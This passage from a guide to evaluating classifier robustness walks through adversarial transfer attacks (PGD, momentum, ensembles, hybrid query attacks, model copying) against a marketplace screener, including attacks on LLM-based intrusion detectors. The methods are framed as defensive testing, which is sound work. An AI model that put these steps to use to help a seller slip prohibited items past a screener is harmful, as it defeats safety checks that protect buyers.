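The attack success rates reported in 2018 (37.25%) and 2024 (93.11%) can't be compared to show whether fine-tuned classifiers became more vulnerable, because the two studies used different architectures and measured the budget differently. The 2018 attack aimed to match a target image even when any wrong label was enough, while the 2024 attack aimed only to disrupt the features. The 2024 study also counted every wrong label in the test set as a success, including labels for pictures that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

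That last choice probably didn't inflate the results much. On a CIFAR-10 classifier fine-tuned from DINO, Ban and Dong's attack scored only 8.43% by the same measure, so the classifier's error rate without an attack was probably no higher than that. Under the newer attack, its error rate was 74.82%.

The attack's success rate was only 37.09% on a house-number classifier fine-tuned from DINO. Average success across four datasets fell as the transformer got larger, from 93.07% on a small one to 88.25% on the standard size and 75.25% on a larger one. Larger encoders may therefore be harder to attack, but the trend is uncertain because Zheng and colleagues report different results for the standard size in their main experiment, apparently for the same models. The attack did much worse when the encoder's developer had trained it to resist adversarial examples, with success below 30% after full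 fine-tuning.

Zhou and colleagues also fully fine-tuned one encoder on each of their four tasks and report that both the noise pattern and the patch still worked well.

There is less evidence on attacks that aim for a particular label, and it conflicts. Wang and colleagues report 1.1% success. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned six encoders on STL10 and report average success between 84.26% and 100%. They say the encoders had almost finished learning before fine-tuning began, so their weights barely changed. The six exclude the three encoders that had best resisted attacks made with CIFAR-10 pictures against a frozen encoder on the same task. The result shows that light fine-tuning on a similar task offers little protection, at least for encoders that were already easy to attack. It doesn't cover heavy fine-tuning on a very different task.

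"Full fine-tuning" tells a reader which weights were allowed to change, but nothing about how far they moved. The engineers can measure the effect on the features directly. Let f be the public encoder and f′ the fine-tuned one, and suppose their features differ by at most ρ for both the altered picture and the target image. If the seller has matched the two pictures to within η on the public encoder, then on the deployed one

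‖f′(x′) − f′(t)‖ ≤ η + 2ρ

The seller is certain to get his label if η + 2ρ is below the limit for the deployed head, which was 0.4 in the earlier example. If he matches the features to within η = 0.1, the attack is sure to work despite any drift ρ of less than 0.15 per picture.

To estimate ρ, the engineers can run the same photographs through both encoders and record the distances between the resulting features. They should include altered pictures, because the encoders may disagree more on those. If the drift is small, they should treat the encoder as frozen, even if the training code marks it as trainable. A large drift doesn't prove that the screener is safe. The inequality describes the worst case, so an attack may survive more drift than the inequality guarantees, and an attacker who only wants to disrupt the features doesn't need them to match a target.

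A team with a fully fine-tuned classifier should therefore run both kinds of attack on the public encoder before claiming that retraining protects the classifier. If the training code still has the settings for a frozen version, it is worth building that version too and attacking it with the same pictures. Comparing the two success rates gives a much better estimate of how much protection fine-tuning adds than comparing results across papers.

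### Text classifiers

Feature matching is harder with text because an attacker can't change a word slightly, the way he can change a pixel by 8/255. He has to replace, add or remove whole words, and the result still has to make sense. Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, studied classifiers built on two public language models, GloVe and BERT. GloVe gives each word a fixed list of numbers, while BERT's features depend on the whole passage.

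For the GloVe classifiers, the attacker sends the target single words and records how strongly each one indicates a class. He uses 1,000 of these scores and the public word vectors to train a model that estimates the scores of all the other words. He then replaces the words in a text that most strongly indicate the wrong class for his purposes with words that have similar vectors but indicate the class he wants. For example, "terrible acting" in a film review might become "unspeakable directing".

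When Pal and Tople let the attacker replace up to 20% of the words, the attack succeeded about 97% of the time on film reviews and 80% on fake news. On newsgroup posts, the average success rate was 75% with six classes and 41% with twenty. These results required drawing replacements from hundreds of neighbouring words instead of twenty, so some of the altered texts may have read less naturally.

The method needs the target's class probabilities. A service that returns only a label would give the attacker much less to work with.

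Fine-tuning made the word scores harder to estimate from the public vectors, with accuracy falling from 89.3% for frozen vectors to 62.4% for fine-tuned ones. Unexpectedly, the attack on fake news succeeded more often on the fine-tuned classifier, at about 80% compared with 65%. Adding up the true word scores also predicted the fine-tuned classifier's answers better, which suggests that it had come to rely more on individual words, a weakness that an attacker can exploit.

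BERT resisted the word attack, so Pal and Tople tried two others on a fake-news classifier. In the first, they shortened genuine articles, and accuracy on those articles fell from about 90% to 12%. They describe this as a 78% success rate. The weakness came mainly from the classifier's own training data, in which genuine articles tended to be longer, so an attacker wouldn't need a copy of BERT to exploit it. The attack also makes the classifier label real news as fake, while someone spreading fake news wants the opposite.

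The second attack is closer to feature matching. The researchers added sentences from a genuine article to 100 short fake ones, which moved BERT's features for the fake articles towards those of the genuine one. Accuracy fell from 100% to 61%. The researchers had fine-tuned BERT, but at a learning rate of 0.000001, so the public copy was still a good approximation of the deployed one. Some of the altered articles may no longer have been fake news, since much of the text was now true.

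A marketplace that screens the text of its listings wouldn't have this problem with the labels, because a listing for a prohibited medicine is still prohibited if someone adds a paragraph about teapots at the end. Its engineers could append to each blocked listing the sentences from accepted listings that bring its features in the public encoder closest to those of an accepted listing, then count how many of the altered listings the classifier accepts.

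## Testing attacks prepared on other public models

The seller may never work out which encoder the screener uses, or the marketplace may have trained a private one. He then has to prepare his pictures on other public models and hope that the screener misclassifies them too.

The engineers should test attacks prepared on other public models, even though their scope gives the attacker the exact encoder. The scope also lets him use any other public model, and comparing the success rate of these attacks with that of attacks prepared on the exact encoder shows how much the marketplace would gain by switching to an encoder he can't download.

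### Why two models make the same mistakes

A classifier's loss for a label is low when the classifier is confident in that label and high when it isn't. The gradient of the loss lists how much the loss changes when each colour value in the picture is raised slightly on its own. An untargeted attacker wants to raise the target model's loss for the correct label.

Let g_T be the target's gradient and g_S the surrogate's. A small change δ alters the target's loss by about g_T · δ. The attacker can't calculate g_T, so he moves the picture a distance r along g_S instead, and the target's loss changes by about

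r ‖g_T‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. With the target's own gradient he would get r‖g_T‖, so cos θ is the share of the effect that carries over.

An attack can transfer even if the surrogate's gradient is only slightly aligned with the target's. A picture with 150,528 colour values can be changed in so many directions that a random one typically has a cosine of about 0.0026 with any given gradient. A surrogate gradient that has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's is nearly 40 times more aligned than a random direction.

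Separately trained models probably have similar gradients because they learned from similar pictures and came to rely on similar features. If two models both recognise knives partly by the long edge of the blade, a change that disguises the edge will raise the loss of both. In *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) compared the outputs, features and gradients of a classifier with those of seven smaller models. The similarity of the gradients best predicted how vulnerable the classifier was to attacks that used each smaller model.

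The calculation is accurate only for small changes. It also gives an untargeted attacker, who can push the picture across any nearby boundary, more reason to expect success than it gives the seller, who needs the picture to be classified as ordinary goods. The direction that leads to that classification may differ between the two models.

### One attack, step by step

Most transfer attacks build on projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the picture in many small steps. Suppose the seller has put a ten-class head on some other public encoder and trained it on his 2,000 photographs. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, give the untargeted form of PGD. For a chosen label, the sign of the step is reversed, and each round computes

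xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ − α · sign(∇L(xₙ, ordinary goods)))

1. The seller runs the knife picture through the surrogate and calculates the loss L for the label "ordinary goods".
2. He calculates the gradient ∇L, which has one number for each colour value.
3. He keeps only the signs and moves every colour value by a fixed step α in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. He clips the result, so that no value is more than ε from the original or outside the range from 0 to 255.
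5. He repeats this with the new picture.

With ε = 8 and α = 2, a colour value that starts at 120 and goes up every round reaches 128 after four rounds. The fifth round would take it to 130, but clipping returns it to 128. If the sign of the gradient then flips, the value drops to 126.

An untargeted attacker uses the correct label and adds the step instead of subtracting it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the same attack with a single step of size ε.

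### What the refinements add

PGD is very good at fooling the surrogate, but after many rounds its changes may exploit peculiarities that no other model shares, so they may not fool other models. Suya and colleagues sort the remedies into families, four of which matter most here.

Momentum makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. The attacker keeps a running total, mₙ₊₁ = μmₙ + gₙ, and uses its sign to choose the direction of each step. Here gₙ is the current gradient, usually rescaled first, and μ sets how slowly old gradients fade. If the gradient for one colour value is 3, −1 and 2 in successive rounds, plain PGD moves the value one way, back, and forward again. With μ = 1, the totals are 3, 2 and 4, so the value moves the same way every time. A direction that persists over many rounds is less likely to result from a quirk of the surrogate at a single point.

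Awad and colleagues use an attack called MIG, which combines momentum with a smoother gradient, computed by averaging the gradients at 20 brightness levels between a black image and the picture. They report that adversarial images made with MIG transfer between convolutional networks and vision transformers, two quite different designs, and that those made with PGD don't.

With input augmentation, the attacker randomly resizes, shifts or otherwise alters the picture before calculating each gradient. The adversarial change then has to work on many versions of the picture, so it is less likely to depend on the exact position of a few pixels. Augmentation also helps the seller if he isn't sure how the screener crops and resizes uploads.

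Feature-level losses replace the surrogate's class scores with the output of one of its inner layers, because inner features may be more widely shared across models than the final decision. The seller could make the knife's features resemble a teapot's, as he would with the screener's own encoder. But he loses the earlier guarantee, because a close match in another encoder's features doesn't limit how far apart the two pictures are in the screener's. The attack now depends on the two encoders representing teapots in a similar way.

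An ensemble attack minimises the average of several surrogates' losses. Suppose each surrogate's gradient is the sum of a part common to all models and an equally long part of its own, and the individual parts are unrelated. One surrogate's gradient then has a cosine of 0.71 with the common part. For the average of J surrogates, the cosine is 1/√(1 + 1/J), or 0.89 with four. Real surrogates often learned from the same photographs and share some peculiarities, so the fifth or sixth may add less than the formula implies.

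An attacker can use all four together, but he still has to decide when to stop, and his surrogates are a poor guide to that. In Suya and colleagues' tests, the pictures fooled the surrogates almost immediately, while success against the target kept rising long afterwards. Against one adversarially trained target (one trained on adversarial examples to resist them), success peaked after about ten rounds, even though the surrogate's loss kept changing in the attacker's favour. The engineers, unlike the seller, can save the picture at intervals and run every version through the screener.

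### Four commercial services

In laboratory tests, target models tend to resemble the surrogates because researchers often train both on the same public dataset. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) instead tested four services whose models and training data they couldn't see: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud.

They combined different surrogates, training methods and nine attack algorithms into 180 settings. In each setting they altered the same 200 photographs, producing 36,000 altered pictures for object recognition and another 36,000 for classifying faces as male or female. Google didn't offer the second task.

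A service may return several labels for an image, and some may be broader than expected, such as "sport" for a baseball. The researchers therefore listed by hand which of each service's labels counted as correct, and ignored labels below a confidence threshold (50% for Google and AWS, 10% for the other two). They then measured how often the correct label was missing and how often the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate. The first two rows of the table average the results over all the settings with surrogates from ResNet, a common family of image models.

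| Object recognition | Google | Baidu | AWS | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label missing | 23.2% | 19.3% | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| Surrogate's wrong label returned | 10.0% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 9.7% |
| Correct label missing, random noise | 39.1% | 36.7% | 16.5% | 25.4% |

Mao and colleagues compare these averages to what an inexperienced attacker would get by picking a setting at random. They also warn against ranking the services by these averages, because the test covered only ten kinds of object.

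The second row shows targeted success as they measured it, and the result contradicts earlier laboratory work in which targeted attacks almost never transferred. But their measure is easier to meet than the seller's goal. The target was whatever wrong label the surrogate gave, not one the attacker chose beforehand. A picture could also count as a success when the service returned the correct label alongside the wrong one.

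The random noise result in the third row most weakens the case for crediting the surrogates. The researchers added or subtracted 0.1 from every colour value at random, on a scale from 0 to 1, and kept the first pattern that fooled a surrogate, stopping after 1,000 tries. They used no gradients, yet the noise beat the average attack on every service. Some of the attacks in that average were at a disadvantage because they look for the smallest change that works. The noise was also large. A change of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the usual limit of 8/255, and noise of that size may confuse a classifier whatever the attacker knows.

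The random-noise check from the previous section also applies here, because only an attack's advantage over noise at the same budget is evidence that the surrogate helped.

For object recognition, Mao and colleagues compared surrogates pretrained on all of ImageNet, with only the last layer retrained, with surrogates of the same design trained from scratch on a few thousand pictures. The pretrained surrogates were about five points more accurate, but unexpectedly, attacks prepared on them were 1.8 points worse at making the correct label disappear and 2.0 points better at producing the surrogate's wrong label. Given the averages in the table, the first measure fell from about 15% to 13% and the second rose from about 5.6% to 7.6%.

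The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that pretraining leaves the surrogate with decision boundaries that differ from the service's but makes it better at capturing which direction leads to a given class. I suspect that the random noise partly explains the untargeted results. If large changes of almost any kind can make the correct label disappear, then untargeted success is a weak measure of the surrogate's quality. On the face task, pretraining improved the results for both kinds of attack, by 1.9 and 1.3 points, so the split between targeted and untargeted attacks isn't a general rule.

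The seller needs a targeted attack, so a pretrained surrogate is still his better choice. The study offers him some other advice too:

- **Start from a photograph that the surrogate already gets wrong.** Such pictures transferred at least as well as the others once altered, and usually better. A seller can photograph his knife from 50 angles and pick the most confusing picture.
- **Make the surrogate confident in the wrong label.** Success rose almost in line with the gap between the surrogate's two highest class probabilities.
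- **Try several surrogates.** No family of models was best everywhere, and bigger wasn't reliably better. Among four versions of one design, VGG, the version with 16 layers beat those with 11, 13 and 19 by about eight points.

FGSM and another single-step attack also did better than their iterative versions. Hong and colleagues found the opposite in the laboratory, where PGD usually kept more of its strength than FGSM when they moved it to another model. Because these results conflict, the engineers should run both single-step and iterative attacks.

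These percentages describe the services as they were in 2022 or earlier. A provider can replace its model without telling customers, and Amazon says Rekognition keeps learning from new data. A team that relies on a commercial service has to run its own test and record when it did so.

### Robust models as surrogates

Adversarial training is the most widely trusted way to make a model resist adversarial examples. Developers alter training images to fool the model, then train it to label the altered images correctly. Some developers publish the resulting models, so an attacker can download those as well.

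Awad and colleagues asked whether such models make better surrogates. They took ordinary versions of 36 image models and trained an adversarial version of each. For the main experiment, they used eight small surrogates and sixteen larger targets. Half of each group was adversarially trained. They altered 2,000 ImageNet pictures with MIG at a budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on these pictures, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

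| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarially trained surrogates lowered accuracy by a further six points against ordinary targets and a further 35 points against adversarially trained targets. Accuracy fell to 9.02% when the surrogate and target were both adversarially trained convolutional networks.

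The researchers attribute this to adversarial training, which they say makes different models rely on similar robust features. Such a model has learned to ignore faint patterns, so an attacker has to alter something more substantial, which also affects other models.

Comparing the numbers within a column is safer than comparing them across a row. Adversarially trained models are usually less accurate on ordinary images, so some of the errors behind the 13.16% would probably have happened without an attack. The budget is also twice the usual 8/255, and every attack was untargeted.

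Mao and colleagues found a smaller effect on commercial services. Using adversarially trained surrogates made almost no difference to attack success for objects and lowered it by about two points on the face task. Mao and colleagues used an older method of adversarial training, small training sets and different attacks, any of which could explain why their results differ.

The seller can easily include an adversarially trained surrogate by downloading one, so the screener's engineers should add at least one to their ensemble. A team that has adversarially trained its own classifier needs several, because testing with ordinary surrogates alone could make the classifier look far safer than it is.

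### A target of a very different kind

In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) tested whether an unusual target, such as a language model that reads its input as text, offers protection against attacks prepared on other public models. The task was intrusion detection, which sorts records of network connections into normal traffic and types of network attack. Each record is a row of measurements, such as the number of bytes sent, and the language models receive it as a short description in words and numbers.

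Li's attacker never queries the target. He trains a surrogate on public data with XGBoost, a common method for tables that combines many decision trees, and attacks it with a version of PGD. He may alter only the measurements that a sender controls directly, such as the bytes sent, not the server's replies. Li sent the altered records to seven language models on five public benchmarks and kept the 27 model-benchmark pairs in which the model classified unaltered records well enough. For comparison, Li also attacked LightGBM, another tree-based method, and a small neural network. The table shows how often a correctly classified record became misclassified, averaged over budgets from 1% to 50% of each measurement's range.

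| Benchmark | Language models | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 28.6% | 32.0% | 0.9% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 29.3% | 32.7% | 6.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69.1% | 47.8% | 22.2% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 54.0% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 30.8% | 44.1% | 3.9% |

The language models agreed with the surrogate on only 25% to 68% of unaltered records, yet they were much easier to attack than the neural network, which agreed with it on more than 70% in every case. Agreement on ordinary inputs therefore doesn't reliably predict whether attacks will transfer.

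But many of the language models' errors under attack may have nothing to do with transfer. Li compared the attack with random changes of the same size on one of the models, LLaMA3-8B. On RT-IoT2022, the attack succeeded 60.7% of the time and random changes 45.2%. On HIKARI-2021, the attack succeeded 12.6% of the time and random changes 8.9%. Li doesn't explain why the attack's success rate there is so far below the 45.8% reported for the same model in the main experiment. When Li wrote the records in JSON, random changes succeeded more often than the attack on both benchmarks, by 1.5 and 12.0 percentage points.

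Li says the reversal is expected in models trained on the original format, but LLaMA3-8B was one of the models he hadn't fine-tuned. A simpler reading is that this language model is unstable and the surrogate adds a modest advantage that depends on how the record is written.

The scoring favored the attacker in two ways. An answer that matched none of the allowed labels counted as a success, and the altered records could contain impossible values, such as a fraction of a packet. On the one benchmark where Li checked, rounding these values to whole numbers cut success by 22% to 26% at budgets of 15% or more.

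The surrogate in this study was trained from scratch, so the study doesn't measure the value of public pretrained models. It shows that a team can't rely on an unusual architecture for protection. On eight of the combinations, a plain linear surrogate worked about as well as an XGBoost one, with average success rates of 50.5% and 50.1% respectively.

### Adding queries

So far the attacker has prepared his picture without learning anything from the target. But the scope allows the seller 20 blocked uploads, so he can simply keep trying new pictures. If each has a 5% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A low success rate per picture may therefore be enough for a dealer. Attempts with the same knife and the same surrogate won't be independent, but he can vary both.

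Hybrid attacks use the answers more cleverly. Suya and colleagues distinguish two main kinds.

In the first, the attacker uses the surrogate to guide the queries. He can use it to make a starting image that already nearly fools the target. A query-based attack that sees scores estimates the target's gradient by making small random changes and measuring how they affect the scores, which is slow because most random directions are useless. The attacker can also use the surrogate here, since he needs fewer queries if he favours directions close to its gradient.

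In the second case, the attacker uses queries to improve or choose the surrogate. The attacker can fine-tune it on the target's outputs, reweight the models in an ensemble, or find the model whose attacks transfer best. For example, the seller could upload four pictures, each prepared on a different surrogate, and prepare the next batch on the surrogates whose pictures the screener accepted.

The screener returns only its top label, so the seller can't see how its scores change as he alters a picture. But a heavily altered picture of a knife that passes the screener is a better starting point for a label-only attack than a picture of a teapot. If buyers can still recognise the knife, he already has what he wanted and doesn't need to go any further.

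Surrogates can also skew a comparison between attacks. The paper that introduced ODS-RGF, a hybrid attack that takes its search directions from surrogates, reported that it beat the Square Attack, which uses only queries. Suya and colleagues pointed out that the Square Attack had no access to surrogates in that comparison. They repeated the experiment with four surrogates and added Hybrid-Square, the combination mentioned earlier, which uses the Square Attack only on images for which the transfer attack fails.

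| Attack | Uses the four surrogates | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes, for directions | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes, for starting pictures | 100% | 117 |

With equal resources, the supposedly weaker method needed less than a tenth of the queries. Query counts can vary widely around an average of 117, because pictures that transfer at once need hardly any queries and the rest may need thousands. So the engineers should also count how many pictures succeed within the seller's limit.

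If a vendor claims that its classifier withstands a query-based attack, the first thing to ask is whether the attacker had any surrogate models.

### Small versions of a server model

Companies sometimes run a large classifier on a server and release a smaller version that works on phones. Anyone who extracts the small model from the app can use it as a surrogate to attack the large one.

Hong and colleagues measured the effect on 19 pairs of models. In one set of experiments, the server ran ResNet50, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They made smaller versions of it by quantization, pruning (removing many of the model's connections) and distillation (training a small model to imitate the large one's outputs). They also trained some small models separately on the same pictures. The attacker had a budget of 8/255 and up to 4,000 queries per picture, and the server returned its scores.

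The "damage carried over" column covers attacks without queries. It compares the accuracy lost to pictures prepared with PGD on the attacker's model with the accuracy lost to pictures prepared on the server model itself. The last two columns are for a hybrid attack that takes its search directions from the attacker's model.

| Model the attacker has | Damage carried over | Average queries | Success |
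|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 3,047 | 28% |
| SqueezeNet, trained separately | 45% | 1,508 | 67% |
| Another ResNet50, trained separately | 66% | 864 | 82% |
| MobileNetV2, trained separately | 72% | 656 | 87% |
| ResNet18, distilled from the server model | 70% | 752 | 85% |
| Pruned copy of the server model | 100% | 15 | 100% |
| Quantized copy of the server model | 100% | 14 | 100% |

The three separately trained models stand in for a good public model that shares no weights with the server model. Using them more than doubled the attacker's success, which is a strong reason to test them. The pruned and quantized copies helped the attacker far more, almost as much as the server model itself would have.

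The distilled ResNet18, which also shares no weights with the server model, was no more useful to attackers than the separately trained MobileNetV2. Releasing a distilled model may therefore be much safer than releasing a compressed copy, although it still gives attackers a decent surrogate that they don't have to train.

The researchers also tried two commercial tools for building such pairs. With Amazon's SageMaker Edge, the small model was functionally identical to the one on the server, and attacks succeeded almost every time with fewer than 20 queries. With Google's AutoML, the downloaded model did not help the hybrid attack, which succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 23% for an attack with no surrogate.

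The AutoML result is weak evidence of safety. The researchers couldn't calculate gradients from the downloaded file, so they approximated them, and they describe the resulting attack as much weaker than a normal one. The service also accepted only pictures with whole-number colour values, and rounding can erase very small changes. The screener's engineers should save every altered picture as an ordinary image file and reload it before testing, or they may report attacks that no seller could upload.

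If the marketplace puts even a compressed version of the screener in its phone app, its threat model should then include attackers who have the head's weights, even though the full model stays on the server.

### Copying the target

An attacker without a good surrogate can try to train one using the target's outputs. They collect images, send them to the target, and train the surrogate on the images and the labels or scores the target returns. They then run a white-box attack on the surrogate and send the resulting adversarial images to the target.

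Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them about image classifiers. Besides accuracy and fidelity, researchers measure transferability, which is based on how many adversarial examples made for the copy also fool the target. A copy can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another. Suya and colleagues argue that a copy meant for attacks is easier to make than a faithful one, because it only has to share the target's weaknesses.

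The number of queries is the main obstacle. Some methods start with no images and generate their own. Suya and colleagues cite one that needs at least four million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. They also report that the usual ways of training a surrogate from a target's answers fail on complex image tasks.

A pretrained substitute could reduce the number of queries to the target, because it already computes useful features and the attacker needs the target's answers mainly to train a head. The size of this reduction is unclear because, as Oliynyk and colleagues found, papers often don't report whether the substitute was pretrained. The omission also makes it hard to tell which attack was tested. If the substitute happens to start from the target's own base model, the attacker has the target's features too, and apparent copying may be the shared-encoder attack.

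With 20 blocked uploads, the seller can't copy the screener in the usual way. But he can recognize a knife without the screener, so he can train a substitute on accepted listings and photographs he labels himself.

Such a substitute won't reproduce the mistakes peculiar to the screener, which the attacker can discover only from the screener's answers. He therefore learns the most by using his few uploads on borderline items, such as a butter knife or a toy sword. A company that sells access to its classifier by the query faces a much greater risk, because an attacker can buy as many answers as he can afford and no single query looks like an attack.

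## Designing the test and reading the results

The engineers have a scope statement and a set of attacks. They now need to decide which attacks to run under which conditions, and what they can conclude about the screener from the results.

### The test table

Attackers differ mainly in how closely their model is related to the target and how often they can try. A table of these two factors has nine cells. "Same model family" means a relative of the base model with different weights, such as another release, a larger version or a fine-tuned copy.

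| Attacker's model | One attempt | Up to 20 blocked uploads | Thousands of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model | Required | Required, gives the main result | Outside the scope |
| Same model family | Optional | Optional | Outside the scope |
| Unrelated public model | Required, for comparison | Optional | Outside the scope |

Under the scope, the seller has the exact encoder, 20 blocked uploads and any other public model, so all six cells in the first two columns describe things he could do. A seller with the exact encoder can do everything that a seller with a lesser model can, so the engineers should spend most of their effort on the top row. They also need the bottom-left cell to find out how much of the damage depends on the shared encoder.

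Other systems require testing different cells. A company that trained a private encoder can skip the top row but must test the bottom one. A company that sells answers by the query needs to test the right-hand column. For a login system that locks after one failure, testing the left-hand column is enough.

The engineers can still use the right-hand column as a check on their own work by switching off the upload limit on a test copy. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends trying at least one attack that uses no gradients and one that sees only labels. Both should do worse than an attack with full access to the model. If they do better, the classifier's gradients are probably misleading the full-access attack. This problem, called gradient masking, makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

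### Four controls

A success rate doesn't show why an attack worked or failed. Four extra runs on the same photographs help to explain it.

**Random noise of equal size** shows how much damage comes from distortion alone. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, criticise the common practice of counting any wrong label as a success at a budget of 16/255, because a change that large can confuse models that have no weakness in common. They use 4/255 for untargeted attacks and keep 16/255 for targeted ones, since distortion rarely produces one particular label. The seller's attack is targeted, but the screener may label many unfamiliar pictures as ordinary goods, so noise alone could give him the label he wants.

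Random noise should get as many tries as the attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 random draws per picture, but for comparison with a white-box attack. Noise can't replace a real attack. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

**A surrogate of unrelated origin** shows how much the shared weights help the attack. The engineers run the same attack, with the same budget and time, on another encoder that performs about as well and should have had similar kinds of training. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that attacks could transfer poorly between two models of the same architecture if only one had been trained to resist attacks. An adversarially trained surrogate would therefore be a poor control for an ordinary base model.

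Running the same attack on **an undefended copy of the system** shows whether the defence caused a good result. If the attack also fails on that copy, the attack may be weak.

**A white-box attack** shows that the attack code works. The engineers have the head's weights, so they can attack the complete screener. Carlini and colleagues list several things that should then happen:

- An attack with many steps beats one with a single step.
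- A larger budget raises the success rate.
- With a large enough budget, the attack breaks everything.
- Doubling the number of rounds makes no further difference, which means the attack has run for long enough.

If one of these checks fails, the engineers should look for a bug before concluding that the screener is robust. The first and last checks don't apply to transfer attacks, because single-step attacks did better than iterative ones on the commercial services, and a transfer attack can become less effective if it runs for too long.

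### Public models the defender must not see

If the engineers tune a defence against five public encoders and test it with the same five, a good result may show only that the screener resists those five, and the seller can download a sixth. Someone outside the team should hold back some public models until the engineers have finished the defence. The base model can't be one of them, because the engineers already know it.

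Sitawarin and colleagues trained their defended model, PubDef, on PGD attacks from only three or four of their 24 public models. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.3% under the attacks used in training and 88.6% under the most damaging of the others. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 70.6% and 63.0%. These losses are small for a model trained on so few of the attacks.

But the researchers hadn't fully held back the other models. They first chose one model for each of several training methods, then measured the damage done by attacks from all 24 models and swapped in a more damaging model where they found one. They made one swap for ImageNet and none for CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet result comes partly from models that had influenced the training.

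The CIFAR-10 result has a different weakness, which is that every "unseen" model had a close counterpart among the models PubDef trained on. PubDef trained on one model from each of the four groups, which were normal training, adversarial training with an L-infinity budget, adversarial training with an L2 budget, and training to resist ordinary corruption such as blur. It handles new models from familiar groups well, but is much less effective against new kinds of model. Adversarial accuracy dropped by 28.5% when the researchers left out the L2 model and by 31.7% when they left out the corruption-resistant model.

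Shared ancestry can undermine the separation between training and held-out encoders even more easily. Two encoders with different names may be fine-tuned copies of the same original. If the engineers train against one and hold out the other, the held-out encoder may differ little from the one they trained against. Sitawarin and colleagues tried to avoid picking two models with the same architecture or from the same paper, but this doesn't rule out a common ancestor.

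Models can also share weaknesses without sharing weights. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches the classifier. Attacks prepared through one purifier succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average, at a budget of only 4/255. All the systems used the same classifier, which probably helped the attacks transfer. The researchers argue that a shared classifier isn't enough by itself to make attacks transfer, because those prepared through weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger ones.

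The tester should first sort the public models into families and keep each family on one side of the split. Hub records are incomplete, so comparing the models' weights directly is worthwhile. The tester can also use each model to make adversarial changes to the same hundred photographs, then measure the cosine similarity of the changes for each pair of models. A pair that scores well above the others belongs on the same side. In Sitawarin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, changes made on models in the L2 group had an average similarity of 0.24, while random changes to images that small would typically score about 0.02.

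Once the engineers have seen the results for a held-back model, they can't use it as a held-back model again.

### Measures and what they divide by

The figures in this example are invented. The engineers photograph 1,000 different prohibited items, and the screener blocks 920 of the unaltered pictures, so clean accuracy is 92%. Under the scope, an attack succeeds only if the screener accepts the item, so a block under any of the nine prohibited labels counts as correct.

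They then run three attacks at a budget of 8/255. An attack breaks a photograph if the screener blocks the original but accepts the altered version. Adversarial accuracy is (920 − number of photographs broken) / 1,000.

| Attack | Photographs broken | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the base encoder with the tester's own head | 300 | 62% |
| Feature matching on the base encoder | 410 | 51% |
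| Feature matching on an unrelated encoder | 250 | 67% |
| At least one of the three | 560 | 36% |

The screener's adversarial accuracy is 51% under the best single attack and 36% if the attacker may use whichever attack works on each photograph. Let cᵢₐ be 1 if the screener still blocks photograph i under attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. For n photographs,

best single attack: minₐ (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢₐ = 0.51

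best attack for each photograph: (1/n) Σᵢ minₐ cᵢₐ = 0.36

Carlini and colleagues recommend the second calculation. Sitawarin and colleagues use the first, so their results would have been the same or lower if they had let the attacker choose a different attack for each picture.

The right figure depends on how many attempts the attacker gets per photograph. An attacker with one attempt must choose an attack in advance, so 51% is the cautious estimate. If he chose one of the three at random, the average would be 60%. An attacker who can upload all three versions, as the screener's seller can, needs only one to get through, so the right figure is 36%. Each item results in at most three blocked uploads, so the seller can try at least six items before he reaches his limit of 20.

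The 95% interval for an accuracy p measured on n photographs is roughly

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives 48% to 54% for the first figure and 33% to 39% for the second, or about three points either way. These intervals cover only the chance variation in which photographs the engineers took. They assume that the photographs are independent, so ten pictures each of 100 knives would give a less certain result. They also don't account for a fourth attack, which could lower the 36% but not raise it.

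Papers more often report an attack success rate, but they don't all divide by the same number. The best single attack here broke 410 photographs, which is 45% of the 920 that the screener blocked and 41% of all 1,000. If the engineers also counted the 80 photographs that the screener accepted from the start as successes, they would report 49% of all 1,000.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks more than a hundred transfer attacks. It counts an attack as successful whenever the classifier mislabels the altered picture, even if the classifier also mislabels the original. By this measure, a basic iterative attack succeeds 39.7% of the time against an adversarially trained model but only 5.9% of the time against a different defence. The first model probably mislabels many of the pictures even without the attack. Wang, Zheng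 and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only on pictures that every system under comparison labels correctly, although this also leaves out the hardest pictures.

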